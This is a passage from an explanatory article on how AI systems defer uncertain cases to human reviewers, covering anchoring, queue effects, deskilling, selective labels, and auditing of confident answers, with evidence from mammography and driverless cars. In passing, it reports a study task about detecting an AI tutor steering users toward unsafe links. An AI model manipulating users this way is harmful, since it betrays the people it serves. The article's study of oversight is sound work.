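People had more to contribute on some of these tasks. One task was to judge whether an AI tutor was steering a user toward something unsafe, such as a suspicious link. People scored 83.3% and the model 81.7%, a difference of one conversation in 60. People tended to notice manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. Routing cases by type of threat might therefore work better than routing them by confidence, but the researchers didn't test this.

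The study also shows that people can do worse on the cases a confidence rule sends them. The researchers picked out the items with the lowest model confidence in each source, and 122 of these were in the test set. Individual answers were right 28.4% of the time on these items, compared with 43.5% overall. Some of the drop comes from a larger share of difficult puzzles, but the mix of sources alone would have lowered accuracy only to about 39%.

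These were laypeople, and experts might do much better, especially on the graduate-level science questions. The researchers also tested only one model, which may have seen some of the public test questions during training.

### Showing the machine's answer

To help people with the low-confidence items, Xu and colleagues then showed a new group of 46 participants the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

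The help made people about as accurate as the model, but most of the improvement came from items the model had right. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those items and by 5.3 points on items the model had wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Some difference is unavoidable, because a correct suggestion gives away the answer. But participants also tended to favor the first suggestion when the second was right, and on tedious tasks some used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

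Anchoring is the tendency of a person's judgement to shift toward an answer they have already seen. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Both are a particular problem for deferral, because the machine's answer to a deferred case is more likely than usual to be wrong.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) measured anchoring on images that a model had deferred. The model looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. By deferring about 1% of the images, it could reduce the human work from around 300 hours a month to at most 3. The researchers had 198 people each judge 80 deferred images, chosen so that the model was right on half of them, and varied the message shown with each image.

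| Message on the screen | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's answer | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. People did best when they knew the model had deferred but couldn't see its answer. The researchers suggest that telling people that the model had deferred made them expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, although the researchers didn't record how long people looked at the images.

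When people saw only the model's answer, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on images the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. On the latter, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The drop was larger than the gain because the wrong answers could change more judgments. Without any message, people already agreed with the model on 70% of the images it got right, but on only 45% of those it got wrong. People were also more likely to follow the model when they were unsure.

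If these two effects were the same elsewhere, showing reviewers the model's answer would improve accuracy only when the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases (0.63 × 5.1 ≈ 0.37 × 8.7). The Serengeti model was right on about 58% of the images it deferred, so hiding its answers was better. A yes-or-no classifier with an 80% confidence threshold would defer some cases on either side of 63%. The exact break-even point probably won't transfer, though, and Bondi and colleagues expect the results to vary with the task and the reviewers' expertise.

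People may also assume that a machine is more certain than it is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a person and a machine make choices and estimated how confident each was. Across seven experiments, participants consistently thought the machine was more confident, even when both behaved identically. The effect was weaker for subjective judgements about emotions. A reviewer who sees a deferred answer without its confidence score may therefore not realize how unsure the machine was.

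### Hiding it

Hiding the machine's answer prevents anchoring, but knowing that the machine deferred can still influence the reviewer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients described in an online survey. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have more than one of these, and each needs a different treatment.

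Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six more with a model that judged each possible cause separately. About half the clinicians saw all the model's judgements. For the rest, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong judgement, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the judgements the researchers marked for hiding.

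| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions right | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's judgements, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong judgements brought unneeded treatment back almost to the level without AI. But clinicians still missed more of the needed treatments, which may be the more harmful error for these patients. They may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The judgements that remained visible may also have drawn their attention to other causes. This couldn't happen in the Serengeti experiment, where reviewers had only one question to answer about each image.

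Experience with AI may reduce the problem. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. The overall increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

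### Showing it late, or asking for a judgement first

A system can also delay showing its answer, or withhold it until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested both designs in 2021, and a third that showed the answer only on request. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice than designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The experiment didn't use deferred cases, so it doesn't show how well the designs work when the machine is already unsure.

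Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer seems more useful than just delaying that answer, because reviewers can wait out a delay without thinking about the case. It also gives the system a judgement that the machine's output hasn't influenced, as the formulas for combining two judgements require. The company can use these first judgements to measure how accurate its reviewers are without help, and they make cleaner data for later training. If the machine's answer then differs from the reviewer's, the reviewer has a reason to look again.

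Showing reviewers the machine's answer after they have made a first judgement makes each review take longer. The extra time is hard to justify when the machine's answer is little better than a guess, and hiding the answer is then simpler. If the machine is still right fairly often on the cases it defers, its answer may be worth showing.

Another option is to ask people about only part of a case. In a third condition, Xu and colleagues had the model split each low-confidence item into about nine smaller questions, answer the ones it was confident about, send the rest to people, and then assemble a final answer. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long texts, but fell from 35.2% to 29.5% across all the low-confidence items. It fell to zero on the deception tasks, where the model's smaller questions were about the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice,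 and not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

### A queue full of one kind of case

The mix of cases in the queue can also affect reviewers. A classifier tends to be less confident about kinds of cases that were rare in its training data, so it defers them to reviewers more often. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) measured this with three deferral rules. One used the classifier's confidence, one compared that confidence with a prediction of human error, and one trained the classifier and the deferral rule together.

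About 3% of the training images in a set of chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. When the systems deferred 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung, depending on the rule. The researchers then removed training examples of one class from three other datasets, and that class made up a larger share of the deferred cases each time. With images of galaxies, its share rose from about half to about 90% under two of the rules and to 67% under the third.

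To see how this affects people, the researchers had 226 participants sort 150 deferred galaxy images into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Some participants got equal numbers of each, while for others one class made up 90% of the images. Nobody received feedback, learned the mix, or saw the machine's answers.

| Queue | Accuracy on smooth images | Accuracy on non-smooth images | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
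| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the others.) Participants were less accurate on whichever class made up most of their queue. The type of queue had no significant effect on accuracy when the two classes were weighted equally. Overall accuracy fell by 9 or 10 points in the unbalanced queues because nine in ten images belonged to the class that participants judged less accurately.

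Pesenti and colleagues consider two explanations. One is the prevalence effect, in which people become more likely to miss targets that appear in no more than about 10% of images. It is well known from searches for weapons in luggage and tumors in mammograms. This effect would reduce accuracy on the rare class in the queue, but the opposite happened here.

The test-taker's effect gets its name from multiple-choice exams. A student who has answered "B" five times in a row may doubt the pattern and change a correct answer. Similarly, someone who expects a fairly even mix of galaxies may call an image non-smooth because the last eight were smooth. This would lead to more errors on the common class, which matches the experiment's results.

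The participants' sequences of answers also fit this explanation. In the unbalanced queues, the longer people had repeated one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. This didn't happen in the balanced queue. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout the 150 images, so fatigue and lack of practice are unlikely explanations. However, the analysis of switching was exploratory, and the participants were laypeople with little at stake. The prevalence effect could matter more for professionals who look for one rare and dangerous thing.

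A drop this large would change the best threshold. In the earlier example, an error cost as much as eight reviews, so deferral was worthwhile only when the reviewer was at least 12.5 points more accurate than the machine. With reviewers who are right 75% of the time, the machine should defer cases below 62.5% confidence. If an unbalanced queue reduces their accuracy to 65%, the machine should defer only cases below 52.5%. But moving the threshold changes the queue again, so the company needs to measure reviewers' accuracy at the threshold it uses.

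Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that their cases may be unevenly distributed, or accounting for the effect in the deferral rule, but they haven't tested either. A company could also even out the queue by adding cases the machine was confident about, but it would have to pay for those reviews.

### When deferral suits the reviewer

Deferral can improve both people's performance and their experience of the work. In a 2023 experiment, Hemmer and colleagues gave some people cases that an AI had delegated to them and gave others a random selection. Those with the delegated cases could become more satisfied with the task and more confident in their own ability, according to Pesenti and colleagues' summary. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of such experiments, adds that people also performed better, whether or not they knew that an AI was delegating to them.

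Part of this improvement may come from which cases people received. If a system sends people the cases they are good at, as learning to defer aims to do, their accuracy will rise even if they work no differently. In Xu and colleagues' study, by contrast, the researchers chose items only because the model's confidence was low, and people found many of those items hard too.

### Losing skill over time

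Regular use of AI might also make professionals less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date.

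The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

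The comparison was not randomized, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also notes that seasonal differences or changes in the kinds of patients could explain the result.

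Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This could mean that the patients or working conditions had changed, or that the doctors had become less careful even with AI. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the tool on other days, so they may just have paid less attention when it was off.

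Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The Norwegian figures count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so they aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

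| Group | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving it up |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving it up |

The tool helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they used it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of performance may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

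The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. For the less experienced doctors, the average time since their first colonoscopy in the trial rose from about 7 months in the first phase to 24 in the last, and what they learned in between could have hidden some loss of skill. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the final phase.

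In both countries, the AI assisted throughout an examination and the doctor still examined every patient. With deferral, by contrast, reviewers no longer see most of the cases that the machine answers confidently, which changes what they practice. They might forget what an ordinary case looks like, or get better at difficult ones by seeing more of them. Random checks of the machine's confident answers would at least keep some ordinary cases in their queue.

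## What the system learns from the cases it defers

A reviewer's answer settles the case, and many systems also use it to re-estimate how accurate the machine is at each confidence level or to retrain the model. Nearly all these answers come from cases the machine was unsure about, so the system learns least about the decisions it makes alone.

### Only deferred cases get a checked answer

Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, so true answers are available only for some cases. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a decision system with data that the same system produced.

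The standard example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses in detail. A defendant in jail can't miss the trial or commit another crime in the community, so nobody finds out whether the detention was necessary. Similarly, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a company may discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if it approved the purchase. These missing outcomes are a problem for learning to defer, which needs true answers to measure how accurate the reviewers are.

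At least people eventually find out whether an approved purchase was fraudulent. But when a machine releases an answer without review, it often gets no feedback. Someone whose comment was deleted may appeal, but hardly anyone writes in to confirm that a deletion was right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that if true answers never arrive for some group of cases, a system can't learn anything about that group without further assumptions.

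With deferral, the missing answers can create a loop:

1. The system defers cases at some confidence level and uses the reviewers' answers to estimate the machine's accuracy there.
2. By luck, the machine gets most of the first few cases right, and the estimate rises above the threshold.
3. The system stops deferring cases at that level.
4. No more answers arrive, so the estimate stays too high.

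Suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 8, as in the earlier example, so the accuracy threshold for skipping review is 87.5%. At one confidence level the machine is right only 80% of the time, so every case should go to a reviewer. The system starts without an estimate of this accuracy, so it defers the first ten cases and stops deferring at that level if the machine got at least nine of them right. The chance of that is 0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2, or 38%. If the system recalculates its average after every further review, the chance that it stops deferring at some point rises to about half. With 1,200 such cases a day, releasing them without review costs 1,200 × (0.2 × 8 − 1) = 720 a day more than reviewing them would, for as long as the system runs.

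Bad luck in the first few cases does less damage than good luck. At a level where the machine is right 95% of the time, it has a 9% chance of getting two or more of the first ten cases wrong. When that happens, the system keeps deferring cases it should release, which wastes reviews. But each review adds evidence, so the average usually recovers.

### Staying pessimistic until the evidence arrives

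In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues base a method on this asymmetry. In their setup, a language model answers questions one at a time and gives each answer one of K confidence levels. The system uses that level and the number of questions already waiting for an expert to decide whether to release the answer or add the question to the queue. The experts are always right but have limited capacity. The system learns whether a deferred answer was right only when an expert gets to it, and it never learns whether a released answer was right.

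If the system knew the machine's accuracy at each level, the best rule would be much like Chow's. The system would defer when the accuracy is below 1 − M/e, where e is the cost of an error and M is the cost of one more review plus the cost of the waiting it causes. As the queue grows, M rises and the threshold falls. In the main tests, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and an expert finished a question in 35% of rounds. Waiting costs lower the threshold from 75% to at most about 69%.

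The system has to learn the accuracies as it goes. In place of the plain average, it uses the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably compatible with the results so far. If the machine got a share p of n reviewed answers right, this is the smallest q below p for which:

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T

Here T is the total number of rounds. The expression in brackets measures how badly an accuracy of q would explain the results. For T = 100,000, the right side is about 14, which gives these estimates:

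| Answers reviewed | Right | Plain average | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% | 88% |

The system no longer starts releasing answers after a lucky run of nine correct out of ten. With a fixed threshold of 87.5%, a level that stays at 90% correct needs about 4,600 reviews before the system releases its answers without review, while a level at 98% needs about 190. Most of the 4,600 reviews are unnecessary in hindsight, but each adds only 0.2 more loss than releasing the answer would. The total of 920 is less than two days' loss from the 720-a-day mistake above.

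The researchers measure success by regret, the extra loss compared with a system that knew every accuracy from the start. If each level's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of questions. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 questions adds about as much regret as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In the worst case, regret grows roughly with the square root of K × T, so quadrupling the number of questions roughly doubles the regret, and regret per question still shrinks toward zero. They also prove that no method can improve on these growth rates in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

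They tested the method on GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). The confidence level was the share of 20 runs that agreed on the answer. They used each dataset's own answers in place of expert answers. The table shows average regret over 100,000 questions for Qwen3-4B, measured in wrong answers.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
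| Pessimistic estimate | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Pessimistic, less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Cautious estimate, queue ignored | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

Taking the score at face value was reasonable on NuminaMath, where agreement was a useful guide to accuracy, but poor on MedMCQA, where even answers on which all 20 runs agreed were right only 79% of the time. Ignoring the queue was worst when the system deferred often. The advantage of the pessimistic rules also grew over time. With ten times as many questions, their regret rose by a factor of 1.6 to 4.4, while regret for the plain average and the face-value score rose about tenfold.

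The plain average did badly because of the loop described above. In 100 runs that differed only by chance, using a smaller model on NuminaMath, the rule's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that deferred less had much higher regret. One good run is therefore very little evidence that the rule works reliably.

Penalizing delay also slows learning. In a separate simulation of 50,000 rounds, a hundredfold increase in the penalty for waiting cut the share of deferred questions from 50% to 23%, which reduced the number of checked answers from about 25,000 to 11,000. Overall accuracy fell from 91% to 81%.

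The model assumes that the machine's accuracy never changes. Once the pessimistic estimate for a level exceeds the highest possible threshold, the system never again defers cases at that level. If new slang or a new type of question later makes the machine less accurate at that level, the system won't detect the drop.

### A queue that never reaches the videos

A case that the system defers may never be reviewed. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies platforms with far too few reviewers to check every post. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. In the paper's model, the system decides whether a post stays up, whether it joins the review queue, and which waiting post a reviewer sees next. The reviewer's decision becomes training data.

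One natural rule is to assume the greatest plausible harm from leaving a post unreviewed, which is cautious much like Saketos and colleagues' estimate. Lykouris and Weng show how this rule can fail. Suppose half of all text posts are harmful and stay relevant for a long time, while 95% of videos are harmful but stay relevant only briefly. Reviewing a text post prevents more harm, so text posts fill their queue, and reviewers always work on the longer queue. The system has no data on videos at first and leaves them up. With probability close to 1, no reviewer ever sees a video, so the system never learns that nearly all of them are harmful.

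Each choice of the next post to review is sensible by itself, but the rule goes wrong because it counts only how a review helps with that post, not how the label would help with later ones. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue that holds one post at a time. A post enters if the system can't yet tell whether its type is mostly harmful, and reviewers take it next. The limit of one keeps this queue from using up the reviewers' time. In a simulation with 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos under the original rule, while under the new one the system identified videos as harmful early on. The failure depends on the mix of posts, and it disappears when videos stay relevant for nearly as long as text.

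The problem doesn't arise in this form in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, because the machine's answers are fixed and all deferred questions share one queue. A real platform with many kinds of content probably needs both a cautious estimate and some capacity reserved for the kinds it has the least data on.

### When reviewers' errors become the truth

Both studies assume that reviewers are always right. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) examines what happens when the same fallible people label the training data and decide the deferred cases. For example, a company that wants to automate part of its hiring but has no suitable data might ask a few employees to judge the first applicants, train a classifier on their judgements, and later send the applicants the classifier is unsure about to the same employees.

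Such a system has no independent way to check which answers are correct, so it treats the group's combined answer as correct and gives more weight to the reviewers who agreed with it. If most moderators misread a dialect, the one who understands it loses influence for disagreeing with them. The classifier learns the majority's mistake, and because its answers now match the moderators', both appear accurate.

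Keswani and colleagues consider a simple case in which three-quarters of the reviewers are biased against group A and the rest against group B. Each reviewer is right half the time on the group they are biased against and always right on the other. If the system starts by picking one reviewer at random, accuracy is 62.5% for group A and 87.5% for group B. The researchers prove that training on the system's own combined answers doesn't reduce this 25-point gap.

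The proposed remedy is to start with outside information about who is likely to be good at what. A platform could ask moderators which dialects they write in, or test them on a few posts with known labels. In a simulation with two reviewers who were each good at a different kind of case, even a weak hint of this sort raised accuracy from 60% to 92%. In a larger test on Twitter posts with 40 simulated reviewers, the system started with the names of two suitable reviewers for each dialect. Accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for a random committee of five, and the results varied by several points between runs. The paper's separate figures for the two dialects appear to be swapped, since they show higher accuracy on the dialect that most of the simulated reviewers were bad at.

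A system can use agreement among reviewers as a substitute for missing answers. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a method that uses experts' consistent decisions as labels, in simulations modeled on a child-maltreatment hotline. The simulations varied how much the experts shared a bias, and the method did best in all of them except the one that represented its known failure mode. It is useful when reviewers' mistakes are mostly individual, but it can't detect a mistake they all make.

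### Retraining on the hard cases

Even perfect labels can mislead a model if they come only from difficult cases. Suppose 1,000 comments contain a certain word and 50 of them are abusive. The machine recognizes most of the harmless ones and defers 100 doubtful comments, of which 40 are abusive. Only 5% of all the comments are abusive, but 40% of the reviewed ones are. A model retrained only on the reviewed comments may start to treat ordinary uses of the word as suspicious. A sufficiently flexible model could learn to tell doubtful uses from ordinary ones, but the reviewed comments include almost no ordinary ones.

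Retraining on deferred cases changes the model's confidence scores as well as its answers. If ordinary comments now get middling scores, the system defers them, which lengthens the queue, but the new reviews gradually correct the problem. If retraining instead makes the model overconfident about some cases, the system stops sending them to reviewers, so nothing corrects the error.

A similar problem arises in active learning, where a model chooses which cases people should label, most commonly the ones it is least sure about. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, argue that this makes the labeled set unrepresentative and can leave the model badly calibrated on new data. Their method first looks for cases where the confidence score seems most wrong, and uses low confidence only to break ties. When they deliberately distorted a digit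 classifier's confidence, their method gave higher accuracy and a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than choosing the least confident cases.

A model's confidence scores may become less reliable without a drop in accuracy. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) tracked calibration over 24 rounds of active learning. In the last five rounds, expected calibration error averaged 5.1% for a model retrained in the standard way and 8.0% and 10.2% for two versions of a hybrid training method, although all three had similar F1 scores. Temperature scaling could correct the drift, but fitting it properly requires a labeled sample representative of all the cases the machine decides.

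### Checking a random sample of confident answers

The most direct remedy is to send some confident answers to reviewers at random. In the original example, the machine decided 6,000 cases a day with 98% confidence and made 120 errors. If its accuracy falls to 93%, it makes 420 errors, and nobody sees the extra 300. A random check of 200 of these cases would find about 14 errors, compared with about 4 at the original accuracy.

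Chance can hide this difference, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate. If it investigates whenever the sample contains nine or more errors, it will raise a false alarm on about one day in 50 and notice the drop on about 94% of days. A fall from 98% to 97% would be much harder to detect, because the expected count would rise only from 4 to 6. The company would have to combine samples from many days.

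On a normal day, the 200 checks prevent four errors, which saves only as much as 32 reviews cost. They are worth doing because they can reveal a problem that costs as much as 300 × 8 = 2,400 reviews a day. If they do, the company should find out which kind of case went wrong, defer that kind for now, and retrain the model with examples of it. It shouldn't defer all 6,000 cases, because 93% is still above the 87.5% threshold.

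To estimate the overall error rate, the company has to account for how it chose which cases to check. Suppose it checks every deferred case, 200 of the 6,000 cases in which the system was most confident, and 200 of the 2,000 in the 90% group. It then weights each error by one divided by the chance that the case was selected.

| Group | Cases | Checked | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
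| 98% confidence | 6,000 | 200 | 14 | 30 | 420 |
| 90% confidence | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Deferred | 2,000 | 2,000 | 584 | 1 | 584 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,400 | 618 | | 1,204 |

The machine's error rate is 26% among the checked cases, but the weighted estimate gives the correct rate of 12%. The same weights can make a retraining set resemble the full range of cases. However, a few mislabeled examples with a weight of 30 can then do a lot of harm.

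Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use a refinement that starts from a cheap prediction for every case and corrects it with the expensive checks. If G is the prediction, H the checked result and π the chance of selection, each case contributes:

- G, if nobody checks it;
- G + (H − G)/π, if someone does.

For the top group, the predicted number of errors is 120. The sample contains 10 more errors than predicted, each with a weight of 30, so the estimate is again 420. When the predictions are good, the corrections are small and the estimate varies less from one sample to the next. To get the most precision for a given budget, Angelopoulos and colleagues check cases more often where the prediction is likely to be far off. With accurate scores, this means sampling the 90% group at about twice the rate of the 98% group. But every case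 must have some chance of selection. A plain threshold never selects the confident cases, and weighting can't correct for cases that have no chance of being checked.

The method also works with inaccurate confidence scores, as long as the company uses them only to sort cases into groups and samples at random within each group. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, of which 80.5% were right. With 200 checked answers, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 2.5 percentage points when each group's share of the checks matched its size. When every group got the same number of checks, too many went to small groups and the error rose to 4.6 points, which is worse than the error of about 2.8 points expected from a simple random sample of 200.

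### Who checks the auditors

Reviewers' mistakes make an audit less reliable. If reviewers are right 95% of the time and the machine is still right on 98% of the top group, the machine will be right on 196 of the 200 sampled cases. Reviewers will wrongly mark about 10 of those as errors and catch nearly all of the 4 real errors. The audit will therefore report about 14 errors, the same number a perfect reviewer would find if the machine's accuracy had fallen to 93%.

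A second reviewer can fix most of this with little extra work. If the company sends only the 14 disputed cases to another person who is also right 95% of the time, about 4 will be confirmed as errors. After a real drop to 93%, about 13 would be. This works only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, so the second should judge each case without seeing the earlier answers. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the audit has the same weakness as Keswani and colleagues' closed pipeline.

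Auditors shouldn't see the machine's answer before they give their own. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a person checked 1,000 of the 19,405 records an AI system had classified, without seeing its labels or reasons. Based on the results, the researchers reduced one of the system's counts to about 42% of its original value.

Auditors' attention is harder to maintain when errors are rare. If the machine is right 98% of the time, an auditor who approves everything without looking is also right 98% of the time, so a manager can't identify careless auditors from their accuracy. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes planting deliberate machine errors among the cases. With 20 planted errors in a batch, an attentive auditor would find most of them and a careless one almost none. The planted cases add to the cost of each real check, and the company has to make sure nobody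 acts on the planted errors.

An AI judge would be cheaper than a person, but people still have to label some cases to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on text questions. Only six would need fewer human labels than checking the answers directly, and none would on a set of questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but correcting for its mistakes would take about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

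## What has happened in medicine, driving and office work

Some of the strongest evidence on dividing work between people and AI comes from breast screening, including a randomized trial with more than 100,000 women. Driverless cars show what can happen when a case deferred to a person can't wait. The evidence from office work is weaker because the main figures come from a benchmark that assumed its reviewers' accuracy.

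### Breast screening with one reader or two

In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Mammograms with the highest score on a ten-point scale went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

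Earlier analyses found that AI reduced the work of reading mammograms by 44% and increased the number of cancers found by 29% (summarized in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). The latest results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

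| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that AI wouldn't raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. It met that aim, as the rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although the summary on ecancer presents the 12% as a reduction. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

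Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 or so might have caused symptoms after the two years, and some might never have done any harm. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing who gets a second reader from the effect of marking suspicious findings.

A cancer risk score is different from the software's confidence in its answer. Suppose the software puts the chance of cancer at 2% for one mammogram, 50% for a second and 97% for a third. Sorting by risk would give the third the most attention. But if the software had to answer "cancer" or "no cancer", its confidence would be 98%, 50% and 97%, and a confidence threshold of 80% would send only the second to a person. The MASAI trial is good evidence for adjusting the amount of human review, but it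 didn't test leaving confident cases to the software, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Referring mammograms by confidence

Two earlier studies tested referral by confidence, but only on past cases. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig and colleagues, 2022) describes software that classified the mammograms it was confident were normal or suspicious and referred the rest to a radiologist. On data from two German screening sites, the software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. But when it classified only the 63% of mammograms on which it was most confident, the combination found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than a radiologist alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the women without cancer.

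CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues described in 2023, is closer to learning to defer. It uses past cases to learn at which scores from an existing AI model the clinicians' decision is more likely to be right than the model's. On British screening data, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading while missing the same share of cancers, and it reduced the clinicians' work by 66%. The benefit depended on the model. In tests with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three.

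Both studies reused decisions that clinicians had already made in ordinary practice. Jabbour and colleagues warn that such simulations can't show how people behave when they know the machine has deferred or when most of their cases are difficult.

The closest prospective test of Leibig and colleagues' approach is PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025. The software labeled mammograms that it classified as normal with high confidence. If a radiologist cleared one that the software had rated highly suspicious, a warning prompted the radiologist to look again. Screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

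The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments didn't account for. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. PRAIM therefore supports using the machine's confidence to direct radiologists' attention, but it doesn't support removing radiologists from the cases where the machine is confident.

### How a driverless car gets advice

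A radiologist can read a mammogram days after the examination, but a driverless car may need an answer while it is blocking a lane. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses remote workers who give advice but don't drive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars.

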